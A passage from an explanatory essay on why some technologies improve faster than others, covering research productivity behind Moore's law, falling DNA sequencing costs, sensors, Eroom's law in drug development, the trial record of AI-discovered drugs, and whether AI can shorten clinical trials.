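A field can also keep up a fast pace by hiring more researchers. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, start from a simple identity:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimates the number of researchers behind Moore's law by adding up research spending at about 40 semiconductor companies and equipment makers, then dividing by the average wage of college-educated workers. That number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years. Research productivity, the growth rate divided by the number of researchers, therefore fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8% a year. At 2014 research productivity, the researchers of 1971 would have increased the number of transistors on a chip by only about 2% a year instead of 35%.

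The size of the fall depends on which research spending is included. Bloom and colleagues' narrowest measure for the whole industry gives a factor of 8, and a broader one gives 26. Counting only Intel and AMD gives 352, but that figure is misleading because Intel did 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971 and grew much larger afterwards. On every measure, sustaining Moore's law took a large increase in research effort.

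Growth in research effort can't explain why chips improved so much faster than crops. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* summarises Bloom and colleagues' results for major American crops. Between 1969 and 2009, yields grew by about 1.5% a year, not quite doubling, while research effort rose between sixfold and 24-fold. Chip makers increased their research effort by a similar factor, and transistor numbers doubled more than 21 times. Each doubling required only about 14% more researchers than the one before, probably because of the physics and design of chips.

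Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* makes a related objection to the phrase "harder to find". After 25 doublings, a chip is over 30 million times as dense as it was at the start, and the next doubling adds as much density as all the earlier ones combined. It would be strange if that took no more work than the first doubling. Bloom and colleagues partly concede the point, writing that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might be a more accurate title for their paper.

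If research effort sets the pace, software should keep improving quickly only while companies keep adding researchers, and improvement in machinery and building methods should slow wherever research budgets stay flat. Findings are mixed. In *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, Clancy reviews Bloom and colleagues' work alongside other evidence and broadly agrees with them. But the domains that kept to Moore's law without exponential growth in patents are hard to reconcile with the idea that every field needs ever more inventive effort to keep improving at the same rate.

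Bloom and colleagues estimate that, across the American economy, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s and research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. They infer the supply of ideas from productivity growth, which also depends on whether businesses use the ideas. The most detailed challenge comes from Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026). In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, they matched patents to confidential census records covering all American firms with employees, and found that patents per dollar of research rose between 1977 and 2017. A firm that raised its research spending by 10% typically obtained about 2.6% more patents in the late 1970s and about 4.8% more by the mid-2010s. The link between a firm's patents and its growth did not weaken, but the part of growth that patents do not account for declined.

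Patents are an imperfect count of ideas, as Fort and colleagues acknowledge, and the ideas that matter most for growth may be ones that nobody patents. Their results also do little to change the finding that each doubling of the number of transistors on a chip takes more researchers. That number directly measures the technology, so slow adoption elsewhere in the economy cannot explain the trend. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) describes the wider dispute as unsettled, with critics on both sides.

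If Fort and colleagues are right, much of the slowdown in economic growth comes from what happens after the research is done. Asterisk argues that productive firms have become worse at taking customers from less productive ones. It lists regulatory barriers, the market power of established companies, and weaker financing for new companies as possible causes, but does not establish which matters most.

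## Why have sensors and DNA sequencing improved so quickly?

Sequencing a human genome, or reading the order of its roughly three billion pairs of DNA bases, cost about $95 million in September 2001 and $562 in May 2022. Performance per dollar rose almost 170,000-fold, while doubling every two years would have raised it about 1,300-fold. These figures come from the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), which collected costs from the sequencing centres it funded. They imply a continuous rate of improvement of 58% a year, twice the rate in Triulzi and Magee's record, so the estimate depends heavily on the choice of data and years.

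### How sequencing became cheap

Sequencing costs fell very unevenly. The table uses the cost series from Wetterstrand and LoTempio's *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*, with doubling times calculated from the first and last cost in each period.

| Period | Cost per genome at the start | Cost per genome at the end | Doubling time of performance per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 to October 2007 | $95.3 million | $7.1 million | 1.6 years |
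| October 2007 to October 2011 | $7.1 million | $7,743 | 5 months |
| October 2011 to April 2015 | $7,743 | $4,211 | 4 years |
| July 2015 to May 2022 | $1,363 | $562 | 5 years |

Until late 2007, the centres used Sanger sequencing, in which each DNA fragment passes through its own thin tube, so reading more fragments at once meant adding more tubes. The machines that replaced this method read fragments in parallel on a glass plate called a flow cell (Genetic Literacy Project, *The $100 genome*, 2023). Technicians break the DNA into short pieces and spread them over the plate. The machine attaches a colour-coded tag to a base on each fragment, lights the plate with a laser and photographs the colours, then repeats this for the next base. All the fragments on the plate share the same dose of chemicals and the same photographs, so packing fragments more densely makes each one cheaper to read,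 much as packing more transistors onto a chip makes each transistor cheaper.

The new machines read only 75–150 bases at a time, instead of 500–600. Short pieces are harder to put in order, so NHGRI's *Cost Categories* assumes that a centre must read each part of the genome 30 times with the new machines, compared with six times before. Between October 2007 and April 2008, the cost of a million bases of raw sequence fell 26-fold, but the estimated cost of a genome fell only about fivefold. Short reads also need a finished reference genome to show where each piece belongs. The Human Genome Project had already produced one, at a total cost of $2.7 billion.

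The break in 2008 came from replacing one technology with another. A smaller break followed in 2015, when the cost fell by two thirds in three months. Wetterstrand and LoTempio attribute this to Illumina's HiSeq X Ten, which used largely the same chemistry but ran many instruments side by side.

The decline in cost looks much steadier when measured against production instead of time. From 2001 to 2007, the cost of a genome fell by about 40% with each doubling of the centres' cumulative output. The figure was about 50% during the four years of rapid change, when output grew 870-fold, and 39% from then until 2022. These are roughly twice the rates for solar panels. They probably overstate the effect of experience in later years, because NHGRI counted only its own centres and other laboratories were sequencing on a large scale by then. Cheaper sequencing also caused much of the growth in output.

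Rob Carlson, who has tracked the cost of reading and writing DNA since 2000, attributes most of the improvement in sequencing to competition between technologies. In posts collected with *On DNA and Transistors*, he contrasts sequencing with chips, where Intel set a pace that its rivals could not match. The later history partly supports him. Illumina had displaced its early rivals by 2013, and costs then fell slowly for most of a decade. When a start-up called Ultima Genomics announced a $100 genome in 2022, Illumina soon responded with a machine that could sequence one for $200. But Illumina also produced the large drop in 2015, when it had little competition.

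### What a $60 genome leaves out

Prices have kept falling since NHGRI's series ended. Ultima Genomics (2025) cut its price to $0.24 per million reads and advertised an $80 genome. In October 2026, it lowered the genome price to $60 on a machine that can sequence up to 60,000 genomes a year. Element Biosciences promises a $100 genome from a benchtop machine that costs $689,000, according to Future Timeline's *First benchtop $100 genome system* (2026).

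These prices mostly cover the reads. At $0.24 per million, $80 buys about 333 million reads and leaves nothing for staff or equipment. A laboratory that bought Element's machine and sequenced 1,000 genomes a year for five years would spend $138 per genome on the machine alone. NHGRI's $562 includes labour, overheads and a share of the equipment, so the drop from $562 to $60 is not a ninefold fall in the same cost. NHGRI's figure also excludes some costs, namely quality control, assembling the sequence and interpreting it.

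Cheaper genomes are also less complete. PacBio (2026) lists a genome made from much longer reads at $345, and Illumina (2026) charges $395, including analysis, for one that covers regions short reads handle badly.

Hospitals pay far more. *Implementing whole genome and transcriptome sequencing for cancer patients in routine healthcare* (Altbürger, Menzel and colleagues, 2026) calculates the cost of a German test that reads a patient's tumour genome 100 times and normal genome 30 times, and sequences the tumour's RNA. The test costs €5,273 per patient at a hospital with 300 cases a year, and €3,455 at one with 2,000. The flow cell accounts for €2,060 of each figure, so even if flow cells were free, the test would cost €3,213 at the smaller hospital and €1,395 at the larger one. Allowing for backup machines and staff absences raises the smaller hospital's cost from €5,273 to €7,611.

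McElwee, Sansom and colleagues (2026), in *The cost and cost-effectiveness of whole-exome and whole-genome sequencing*, reviewed detailed cost studies and found that one clinical genome cost £2,114 to £4,423 in 2024 prices. Most of the machines in those studies are now out of date, and clinical costs fall when the machines improve. A French study in the review found that sequencing only the protein-coding part of a cancer patient's genome cost €1,921 per sample in 2015 and €804 in 2018.

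### Why writing DNA improved more slowly

DNA synthesis, or writing DNA, means making a strand with a chosen sequence. Carlson (2022) published surveys showing that the price of short strands fell from $0.15 a base in 2003 to $0.05 in 2017, halving about every nine years. The price of whole genes, which companies assemble from short strands, fell from $4 to $0.02 a base, about as fast as Moore's law. Over the same years, the cost of reading DNA fell more than 100,000-fold.

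Gene prices seem to have stalled since 2017. Twist Bioscience lists gene fragments from 7 cents per base pair, or 3.5 cents per base, which is more than Carlson's figure for that year, though large customers may pay less. The service has improved, however. Twist quotes two to four working days for fragments, whereas Carlson was hearing of waits of weeks or months for genes around 2016. Elegen now sells error-checked copies from 7 cents per base pair.

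*DNA Synthesis and Sequencing Costs and Productivity for 2025* (Carlson, 2025) compares how many bases one person can read or write in a day using commercial instruments. Reading has outpaced Moore's law. The line for writing stops in 2008 because Carlson knows of no new synthesis instrument or relevant performance figure since then. One exception is the benchtop DNA printer launched by DNA Script (2021), which has a published output of 96 strands of up to 60 bases in about 13 hours. It does little to change the trend, because a full run makes at most 5,760 bases, and matching Carlson's 2007 figure of 2.5 million bases per person per day would take more than 400 runs a day.

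Chemistry is one reason for the gap between reading and writing DNA. The standard method of writing it adds one base at a time, and each addition takes 4–10 minutes, according to *Directed assembly of single-stranded DNA fragments for data storage*. Some additions fail, and the failures compound. *DNA storage* gives an example in which 99% of additions succeed. Only 0.99^120, or 30%, of strands 120 bases long come out complete, and at 200 bases the figure is 13%. Reading errors are easier to correct because a machine can read the same stretch 30 times and use the most common result, while a wrong base in a written strand stays there until somebody finds and replaces it.

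Demand is another reason sequencing has improved so quickly, since every new patient or tumour is another genome to read. Similarly, a phone maker needs billions more transistors for each new phone. Demand for synthetic genes has been lower, because a company that makes a protein in yeast needs only one correct copy of the gene, which the yeast then copies. In 2014 the world market for synthetic genes was only $137 million, according to a survey that Carlson quotes. Many synthesis companies went bankrupt, some after selling DNA for less than it cost them to make.

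Writing DNA can also benefit from parallel production. Companies now make thousands of different strands side by side on small arrays, and Carlson reports claimed prices between $0.00001 and $0.001 per base. Each strand is made in a tiny quantity, but there is enough to assemble genes.

Light oversight can't fully explain why DNA sequencing became cheap, because DNA synthesis has developed under similarly light oversight and improved much more slowly. American companies can sell research instruments for either one without first proving that the instruments benefit patients. Many DNA suppliers screen orders for sequences from dangerous pathogens, but screening doesn't explain why the chemistry of synthesis takes minutes to add a base.

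### What sensors inherit from chips

A digital camera's image sensor is a chip, so it can use the factories and methods that the computer industry has already paid for. Quality Magazine reports that pixels have shrunk from 10 micrometres across to 0.8, mainly to reduce cost. A processed silicon wafer costs between $4,000 and $14,000, so fitting more sensors on it makes each one cheaper. A 0.8-micrometre pixel takes up about 1/156 of the area of a 10-micrometre one, but the cost falls by less than that because finer features require more expensive wafers. Smaller pixels also collect less light, and the newest are not much wider than a wavelength of red light.

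Lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, has recently become cheaper quickly. Hesai (2026), a Chinese manufacturer, reported revenue of RMB3,028 million and shipments of 1.62 million units for 2025, or about RMB1,870 ($267) per unit. Internet Info Agency (2026) reported that shipments grew by 223%, and *Hesai Technology sees annual revenue hit new high in 2025* (Monika, 2026) reported that revenue grew by 46%. These figures imply revenue of about RMB4,140 per unit in 2024, so revenue per unit fell by 55% in a year.

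Some of this fall reflects a change in what customers bought. Dolphin Research attributes the drop in Hesai's average price partly to discounts and partly to a cheap new model replacing one that sold for several times as much. A single year is also too short to establish an improvement rate. Still, about 85% of Hesai's 2025 shipments went into driver-assistance systems, and cars are a regulated product. Chip manufacturing also helps lidar makers, because they can put many lasers and detectors on a few chips instead of mounting and aligning each one separately.

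Wearable monitors have benefited more unevenly from progress in electronics. A fitness watch measures heart rate with small lights and a light detector, and counts steps with a motion sensor etched from silicon. Phone makers buy similar parts in huge numbers, which makes them cheap for everyone else. A continuous glucose monitor instead gets its signal from an enzyme on a thin filament under the skin, and better transistors don't make the enzyme more accurate. The average error of Dexcom's monitors fell from about 13% in the 2012 model to about 8% in the 2022 model, an improvement of roughly 5% a year. These monitors also need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which may have slowed their improvement.

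DNA sequencing got cheaper partly because other industries had spent decades improving its components. Sequencers are partly sensors themselves. They use cameras to record the colours and computers to match billions of fragments to the reference genome. Ultima Genomics also replaced the glass flow cell with a silicon wafer, which is cheaper and holds more DNA.

### How much light oversight helps

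The maker of a research sequencer has to convince buyers that it reads DNA accurately, and can check this within days using a genome whose sequence is already known. Unlike a drug company, it does not have to show that its product makes people healthier, which can take years. The law requires drug companies to collect this evidence, but doctors and insurers would presumably want much of it anyway.

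In the United States, a company that sells a test kit to hospitals generally needs the FDA's permission unless the kit is exempt, but a laboratory that designs a test and runs it in-house has mostly avoided this step. The laboratory needs federal certification and must show that the test measures what it is supposed to measure, but it doesn't have to show that patients benefit. In May 2024 the FDA issued a rule to phase in its device requirements for these laboratory-developed tests over four years. A federal court in Texas struck the rule down in March 2025, and the FDA formally withdrew it that September.

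There is some evidence that the lighter regulatory route is faster. After the US government declared a public health emergency in early 2020, laboratories needed the FDA's authorisation before they could use their own coronavirus tests. The government's kit was faulty, and few alternatives were available. On 29 February the FDA allowed qualified laboratories to start testing before it had reviewed their applications, and testing expanded over the following weeks. Requiring prior approval had clearly delayed the use of tests that laboratories could already make. However, this is only weak evidence on whether lighter rules make the underlying technology improve faster.

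For wearables, the rules depend largely on what the seller claims. The FDA does not enforce its device requirements for low-risk "general wellness" products, such as a watch that helps people sleep better or exercise more. In January 2026 it extended this policy to some non-invasive wearables that estimate measures such as blood pressure, if companies sell them only for wellness. A company that says its watch detects a heart condition still needs permission, even if the sensor is identical. The wellness policy lets companies sell new sensors early, but customers may not know how accurate the sensors are.

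The rules for gene-edited crops have changed back and forth. In 2020 the Department of Agriculture exempted many plants with edits that conventional breeding could also have produced. A federal court in California threw out that rule in December 2024, which brought back older regulations that focus on whether a plant could be a pest or contains DNA from one. Many edited plants fall outside those regulations too, but developers lost the clear exemption. The FDA offers voluntary consultations on food safety, and the Environmental Protection Agency oversees plants that produce their own pesticides.

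An exemption can save a seed company years of paperwork, but conventional breeding shows that crop improvement would still be slow. American breeders can sell a conventional corn hybrid without federal approval of its genetics, yet hybrid corn yields have improved by only about 1% a year. Each field trial takes a growing season, and breeders need several seasons to tell whether a plant is better or just had good weather.

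## Why have better biological tools not made new medicines cheaper?

*When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) lists several tools besides cheap DNA sequencing that drug researchers have gained since 1950. In the 1980s and 1990s, new methods let a chemist make perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules in a year. Working out a protein's three-dimensional structure with X-rays now takes at most a thousandth of the labour it took in the 1960s. Automated screening has cut the cost of testing a library of compounds tenfold since the mid-1990s. Yet drug companies spent nearly 100 times as much on research for each new drug in 2010 as in 1950, after adjusting for inflation.

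### Eroom's law

In 2012, Jack Scannell, then an investment analyst covering drug companies, and his colleagues coined the name Eroom's law for the fall in the number of drugs the FDA approved per inflation-adjusted dollar of research. The number halved every nine years from 1950 to about 2010, a hundredfold fall.

The fall came almost entirely from companies spending far more, while the number of new drugs stayed about the same. The FDA approved 20 to 30 a year until around 2010, according to Scannell's OECD essay, *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*.

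Approvals are a crude measure of output. A vaccine that protects billions counts the same as a cancer drug that adds a few weeks of life, and the FDA requires much more evidence now than it did in the 1950s. Financial measures also show a decline, though it began later. The industry's net income was about twice its research spending in the early 1960s and is now less than its research spending. Growing profits hid the problem until about 2000, when returns on research began to fall.

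Approvals per dollar stopped falling around 2010. In Lubroth's *A Conversation with Jack Scannell* (2026), Scannell describes them as roughly flat since then. Annual approvals have roughly doubled since 2010, so spending must have roughly doubled too. The Century of Biology's *AI Versus Eroom's Law* cites Scannell for the claim that the decline has steadily continued, but that is not his own account.

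Part of the change is that many new drugs treat rare genetic diseases, where researchers can identify the faulty gene and build a good laboratory model of the illness. These drugs have fewer eligible patients on average, so the number of people who could benefit per research dollar may have kept falling after 2010.

### Four proposed causes

Scannell and his colleagues proposed four causes in 2012, and he still considers them broadly right for the period up to 2010.

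"Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency" (2012) calls one cause the "better than the Beatles" problem. A new drug has to compete with every older drug that still works, and once the older drugs' patents expire, generic copies often cost about a tenth of the original price. Generics made up a third of American prescriptions in 1994 and make up more than 90% now. Companies therefore move to diseases that have no good cheap treatment, which tend to be the ones where research has failed before. This can raise the cost of developing a new drug even if ideas for drugs are as plentiful as ever.

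The second cause was the "cautious regulator". In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, Congress required companies to prove that a drug works before they sell it. Later scandals led to further requirements, and regulators rarely removed the old ones. Scannell told Lubroth that he might now rename this cause, because the name seems to blame the regulator for what are probably wider social expectations. He added that most people would not want to return to 1950, when doctors treated some patients as "experimental material".

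His second thoughts affect what a reformer could achieve, though not what the rules cost. If the public wants this much caution, a more relaxed FDA would probably last only until the next scandal. The timing of the decline also counts against any explanation that relies on one law. Approvals per dollar were already falling before 1962 and kept falling for almost 50 years afterwards, so regulation would fit the pattern only if the rules had tightened steadily.

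The third cause was a habit of trying to solve problems by spending more. Research had been so profitable since at least the 1960s that companies responded to setbacks by hiring more people. Scannell thinks this habit has probably weakened, because recent returns were probably below the industry's cost of capital. That may be one reason the fall stopped, although he does not claim this.

The last cause was too much faith in molecular biology and mass screening, which the 2012 paper called the "basic research–brute force bias". Companies could test far more molecules than before, but the share of drugs that succeeded in clinical trials did not rise for fifty years. Scannell tries to explain why in most of his later work.

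### Predictive validity

Before a company gives a drug to people, it tests many candidates in cells, animals or computer models. The predictive validity of such a test is the correlation between the candidates' scores and how well they would work in patients. A test with a correlation of 1 ranks the candidates perfectly, and one with a correlation of 0 is no better than choosing at random.

Scannell and Bosley turn this into a simple model. Each candidate has a test score *Y* and a true usefulness *R*, both normally distributed, with correlation *ρ*. A candidate goes forward if *Y* exceeds a threshold *y*ₜ, and it is a good drug if *R* exceeds a threshold *r*ₜ. The share of good drugs among those that go forward is then

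*P*(*Y* ≥ *y*ₜ and *R* ≥ *r*ₜ) / *P*(*Y* ≥ *y*ₜ).

Mass screening helps because it lets a company be choosier. A company that needs ten candidates can take the top 1% if it screens a thousand molecules, or the top 0.01% if it screens a hundred thousand. The table shows the formula's results when one molecule in 100 would make a good drug.

| Correlation between test and patients | Good drugs among the top 1% | Good drugs among the top 0.01% (100 times more screening) |
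|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 2.6% |
| 0.2 | 3.4% | 5.9% |
| 0.5 | 13% | 35% |
| 0.6 | 19% | 52% |

With a correlation of 0.1, screening 100 times as many molecules raises the share of good drugs from 1.9% to 2.6%. Improving the correlation to 0.2 instead, with no extra screening, raises the share to 3.4%. Slightly improving a poor test can therefore increase the share of good drugs more than making screening much faster.

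Scannell and Bosley find that raising the correlation by 0.1 beats a tenfold increase in screening over much of the range they studied, but beats a hundredfold increase only in some of it. If the correlation starts at 0.5, for example, a hundredfold increase in screening helps more than raising the correlation to 0.6 (35% against 19%). More generally, they find that mass screening helps a company little if its test is poor but a great deal if its test is already good.

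Adding more tests does not always help either. A second test can reduce the share of good drugs among those that go forward if its results closely match the first test's but poorly match how patients respond.

Antibiotics are the clearest historical case. *Predictive validity in drug discovery* (Scannell, Bosley and colleagues, 2022) reports that researchers around 1930 found more useful drugs by testing a few hundred compounds in infected animals than companies found in the late 1990s and early 2000s by screening about ten million compounds against isolated bacterial proteins. A compound can block a protein in a test tube and still fail to get inside a living bacterium. The animal test was slow, but it checked both for this problem and for whether the compound poisoned the animal.

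Scannell and Bosley hypothesize that companies come to rely on worse tests because good tests fall out of use once they have led to effective drugs. Good models of stomach acid led to excellent ulcer drugs, which became cheap generics and left companies little reason to look for more. In many cancers, poor models have not led to drugs that good, so researchers still use those models decades later. The average quality of the tests in use could then decline even if no single test got worse.

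Nobody has measured this decline directly, and doing so would be hard. Companies almost never give patients the drug candidates that their tests rejected, so they can't find out how many would have worked. Even telling a correlation of 0.5 from one of 0.7 would take hundreds of candidates. Scannell and colleagues estimate that this difference could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars for each drug entering trials.

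Companies also have less incentive to build better disease models than to develop new molecules. A company can patent a molecule, but if it uses a better model to find a promising target, competitors can copy the target as soon as the company publishes early trial results. According to the OECD essay, about 1,500 cancer compounds were in human trials in 2018 based on models that almost everyone involved considered inadequate.

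None of this depends on regulation, since mouse tests would be just as unreliable in a country with no drug regulator. Poor tests also limit what AI can do. A model trained on them will become very good at predicting their results, but those results are a poor guide to how a drug will work in people. Scannell is more hopeful about companies that start from human data and use AI to get more out of it.

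### How much time can faster discovery save?

Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the limit on what a company can gain by speeding up one stage of a process. If a stage takes up a fraction *p* of the total time and becomes *s* times faster, the new total is

(1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*

of the old one. Even if the stage becomes instantaneous, the total falls by no more than *p*.

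Rentosertib, for example, is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that progressively scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the protein that the drug acts on and to design the molecule. *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* reports that the work from choosing the protein to refining the molecule took about 18 months, compared with the usual four to five years.

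Human trials began in 2021, and the final one should run until the end of 2029, according to City News Service's *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026). That makes roughly eight and a half years of trials after a year and a half of discovery. If discovery would have taken 4.5 years without AI, the total would have been 13 years instead of ten, so AI cut the total by about 23%. That gain would be hard to repeat, because discovery is now such a small part of the total. Even an AI that designed the drug in an afternoon would save at most another 15%.

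Only part of the eight and a half years of trials is biologically necessary, however. The final trial gave its first patient a dose in September 2026 and will last about 40 months, but patients will take the drug for only 52 weeks. The other 28 months or so must be for recruiting 320 patients at 47 Chinese hospitals, administration and analysis. Better organisation could shorten that part, but not the 52 weeks of treatment.

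Zuojun Xu, the lead investigator, expects approval three to four years after the final trial starts if all goes well (Insilico Medicine, 2026). The earliest likely date is therefore late 2029, and 2030 is at least as plausible.

At first sight, costs follow a similar pattern. The Century of Biology cites a 2024 report for the US government which found that work before human trials makes up 7% of a drug's out-of-pocket costs, while the three phases of trials make up about 68%. By Amdahl's reasoning, making the work before trials free would cut those costs by only 7%.

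Better discovery could save money mainly by raising the share of drugs that succeed in trials, which that calculation leaves out. About nine in ten drugs that enter trials fail, so a company pays to test roughly ten for each one approved. If AI raised the success rate from 10% to 20%, the company would need to test only five, and the cost of trials per approved drug could fall by about half even if no trial became any faster. The Century of Biology, whose author invests in young biotech companies, points out that better discovery has raised success rates before. Drugs whose mechanism has support from human genetics are two to three times as likely to succeed.

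### How AI-derived drugs have done in trials

Drugs normally go through three phases of trials. Phase 1 checks safety in a small group, phase 2 is the first real test of whether the drug helps patients, and phase 3 tries to confirm the benefit in a larger group.

The most widely cited evidence is *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024), which found that drugs from biotech companies built around AI had a phase 1 success rate of 80–90%. According to *The Omics-Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost-Effective Precision Medicine*, the analysis covered 75 compounds, but only 24 had phase 1 results and only ten had phase 2 results. Newer figures in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) compare AI-enabled programmes at small companies with other programmes at companies of the same size.

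| Phase | 2024 analysis | Industry average | 2026 figures (Roland) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 of 24 succeeded (88%) | 40–65% | 75%, well above comparable programmes |
| 2 | 4 of 10 succeeded (40%) | about 40% | level with comparable programmes |
| 3 | no track record | about 58% | too few to analyse |

With only four successes in ten, the phase 2 result in the 2024 analysis is nearly useless as an estimate. The 95% confidence interval runs from 12% to 74%, so AI-derived drugs could succeed far more or far less often than average. The 2026 figures matter more because they point the same way and include a proper comparison group, though Roland warns that this sample is small too.

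The phase 1 result is stronger. The interval for 21 successes out of 24 is 68% to 97%, just above the industry's usual range. But *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports the objection that most AI programmes have chosen well-understood biology and chemistry that was unlikely to cause safety problems. Conventional drugs with the same targets might also have done well.

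*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* offers a convincing explanation for the difference between the phases. Phase 1 mainly tests the molecule, and AI seems good at designing molecules that the body tolerates. Phase 2 tests whether acting on the chosen target helps with the disease, and so far AI has not clearly improved the choice of targets. Scannell's account would predict this, since better chemistry does not make a laboratory model more like a patient.

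If the pattern holds, the savings will be modest. Out of 100 drugs entering trials, 88 would reach phase 2 instead of about 50, and 35 would pass it instead of 20. Companies would get more drugs from the same number of candidates, but they would still run an average of 2.5 phase 2 trials for each success. ProMarket reports that Boston Consulting Group, which carried out the 2024 analysis, also considers the net effect positive but modest.

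More trial results are coming. IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026) cites a count of 117 AI-enabled treatments that had entered human trials, of which 60 had completed phase 1. Some prominent candidates have already failed. *AI in Drug Discovery* lists Recursion's REC-994, which showed limited efficacy. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) describes a Verge Genomics drug for the nerve disease ALS that did not get past an early trial.

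Rentosertib has the most encouraging results so far. Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III* reports that in a phase 2 trial with 71 patients, those on the highest dose could breathe out 98.4 millilitres more air after 12 weeks, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20.3 millilitres less. But the trial was small, and 12 weeks is short for a disease that progresses over years. Insilico's own co-chief executive, Ren Feng, told City News Service that AI-developed drugs have not yet shown a higher clinical success rate, mainly because too few have completed late-stage trials.

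No regulator has yet approved a drug for which AI both found the target and designed the molecule. The closest candidate is zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug that Nimbus Therapeutics and the software company Schrödinger designed with heavy use of physics simulation. The FDA is reviewing it and should decide in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). A looser definition that counts new uses for old drugs could include baricitinib, an arthritis drug that the company BenevolentAI identified with its software in 2020 as a possible covid treatment. The FDA approved it for that use in 2022.

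### Would better drugs make trials faster?

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, expects AI to shorten trials as well as discovery. In an interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel remarked that most trials fail because the drug does not work. Amodei speculated that as AI gets better at designing drugs, trials will become much faster and might take one year.

In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026), Teslo replies that this confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. Recruiting 1,000 patients and waiting for side effects take time whether or not the drug is good. Teslo, who co-founded a project to make trials cheaper and faster, argues that a lack of intelligence is rarely the main barrier to progress, and compares drugs to housing in London, where people have known how to build homes for centuries.

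Teslo is right that the two are different, but they are more closely connected than her reply suggests. A trial of a very effective drug can be much smaller or shorter. A standard formula for trials that count events such as deaths or fractures is

events needed ≈ 31 / (ln *h*)²,

where *h* is the risk on the new drug divided by the risk in the comparison group. (The 31 assumes two equal groups, a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect.) If a drug cuts the risk by a fifth, *h* is 0.8 and the trial needs about 630 events. If it cuts the risk in half, the trial needs only 65.

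If 2% of untreated patients break a bone each year and the trial has 10,000 participants, the weaker drug needs about three and a half years of follow-up and the stronger one about five months. Teslo mentions in a footnote that trials can stop early when a drug does extremely well, but says this is not a general solution.

There are two good reasons to agree with her that it isn't. First, new drugs often have to compete with old ones. If an existing treatment already prevents half of all fractures, even an excellent new drug has less room to do better, and a small difference takes a long trial to detect. Second, a five-month trial can't show whether the benefit lasts or whether harm appears in the third year. Amodei's one-year estimate is plausible for diseases whose outcomes appear within weeks or months, such as many infections. It is much less plausible for osteoporosis, and hardly plausible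 at all for a drug meant to slow ageing.

Osteoporosis is also Teslo's main example. The disease has an unusually good animal model, a rat without ovaries, and 83.7% of its phase 3 trials succeed, compared with an average of 57.8%. Yet only two drugs are in late-stage development. A phase 3 trial typically needs 10,000 to 16,000 patients for three to five years and costs between $500 million and $1 billion. Teslo concludes that the cost of proving a benefit drove investors away.

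This counts against the view that better laboratory models would be enough to revive drug development. But osteoporosis also has cheap and effective generic drugs, so Scannell's "better than the Beatles" problem could also explain the lack of investment. We therefore can't tell from this example how much of it is due to trial costs.

Teslo also cites a 2015 study of cancer research as evidence that long trials deter investment. It found that blood cancers attracted 112% more private investment than solid tumours. The FDA accepts early signs of benefit in about 92% of its approvals for blood cancers, but in only about half of those for solid tumours, so trials for blood cancers can be shorter. The researchers estimated that bringing a treatment to market one year sooner raises research investment by 7% to 23%. If AI makes discovery cheap but leaves trials as they are, companies will probably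 concentrate even more on diseases whose trials give quick results.

Another argument is that AI needs much more human data to make better predictions about patients. Most AI systems for drug development learn from data on cells and animals, which are poor predictors of how patients will respond. Early trials are the main source of human data, so running them faster could improve AI, which could then improve the drugs that enter later trials. Michael Levitt, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, told an audience in Shanghai that good computer models exist for proteins but not for patients. But he also said he would not be surprised if phase 3 results became predictable within five years.

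### What trials protect against

Almost every drug that enters trials looked good in animals or cells, but about 90% fail. Some fail for commercial reasons, but many turn out to be useless or harmful. If companies could sell drugs based on laboratory results alone, doctors would have no reliable way to pick out the few that work.

Trials also reveal unexpected harms. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one patient in 1,000, researchers need to treat about 3,000 people, however effective the drug is. Rentosertib's phase 3 trial has 320 patients, so even if all of them took the drug, the trial would have a 27% chance of revealing such a side effect. Regulators accept smaller trials for rare and deadly diseases because patients have more to gain, and they rely on monitoring after approval to catch rare harms.

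Companies can shorten some trials by using a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that predicts how patients will do. For example, a company could measure bone density instead of waiting for fractures. Teslo recommends validating more surrogates, and says AI could help find them. She describes a 12-year effort to qualify bone density for osteoporosis trials, which faced scattered data, weak funding and a slow, opaque approval process. Any company can use a surrogate once regulators accept it, so no single company has much reason to pay for the work.

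Relying on a bad surrogate can kill patients, though. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, assuming this would prevent sudden death. When researchers later ran a large trial that counted deaths, patients taking either of two of these drugs died at more than twice the rate of those on a placebo.

Teslo also proposes that the United States copy Australia's system for early trials. An American company must usually apply to both the FDA and an ethics board before its first human trial. In Australia, an ethics committee reviews most early trials and the company only notifies the regulator, which can inspect or stop the trial. Industry leaders told Teslo in informal interviews that Australian sites start giving patients the drug about twice as fast, though this figure is rough. The proposal would keep the independent ethics review and remove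 only the FDA's review before the trial.

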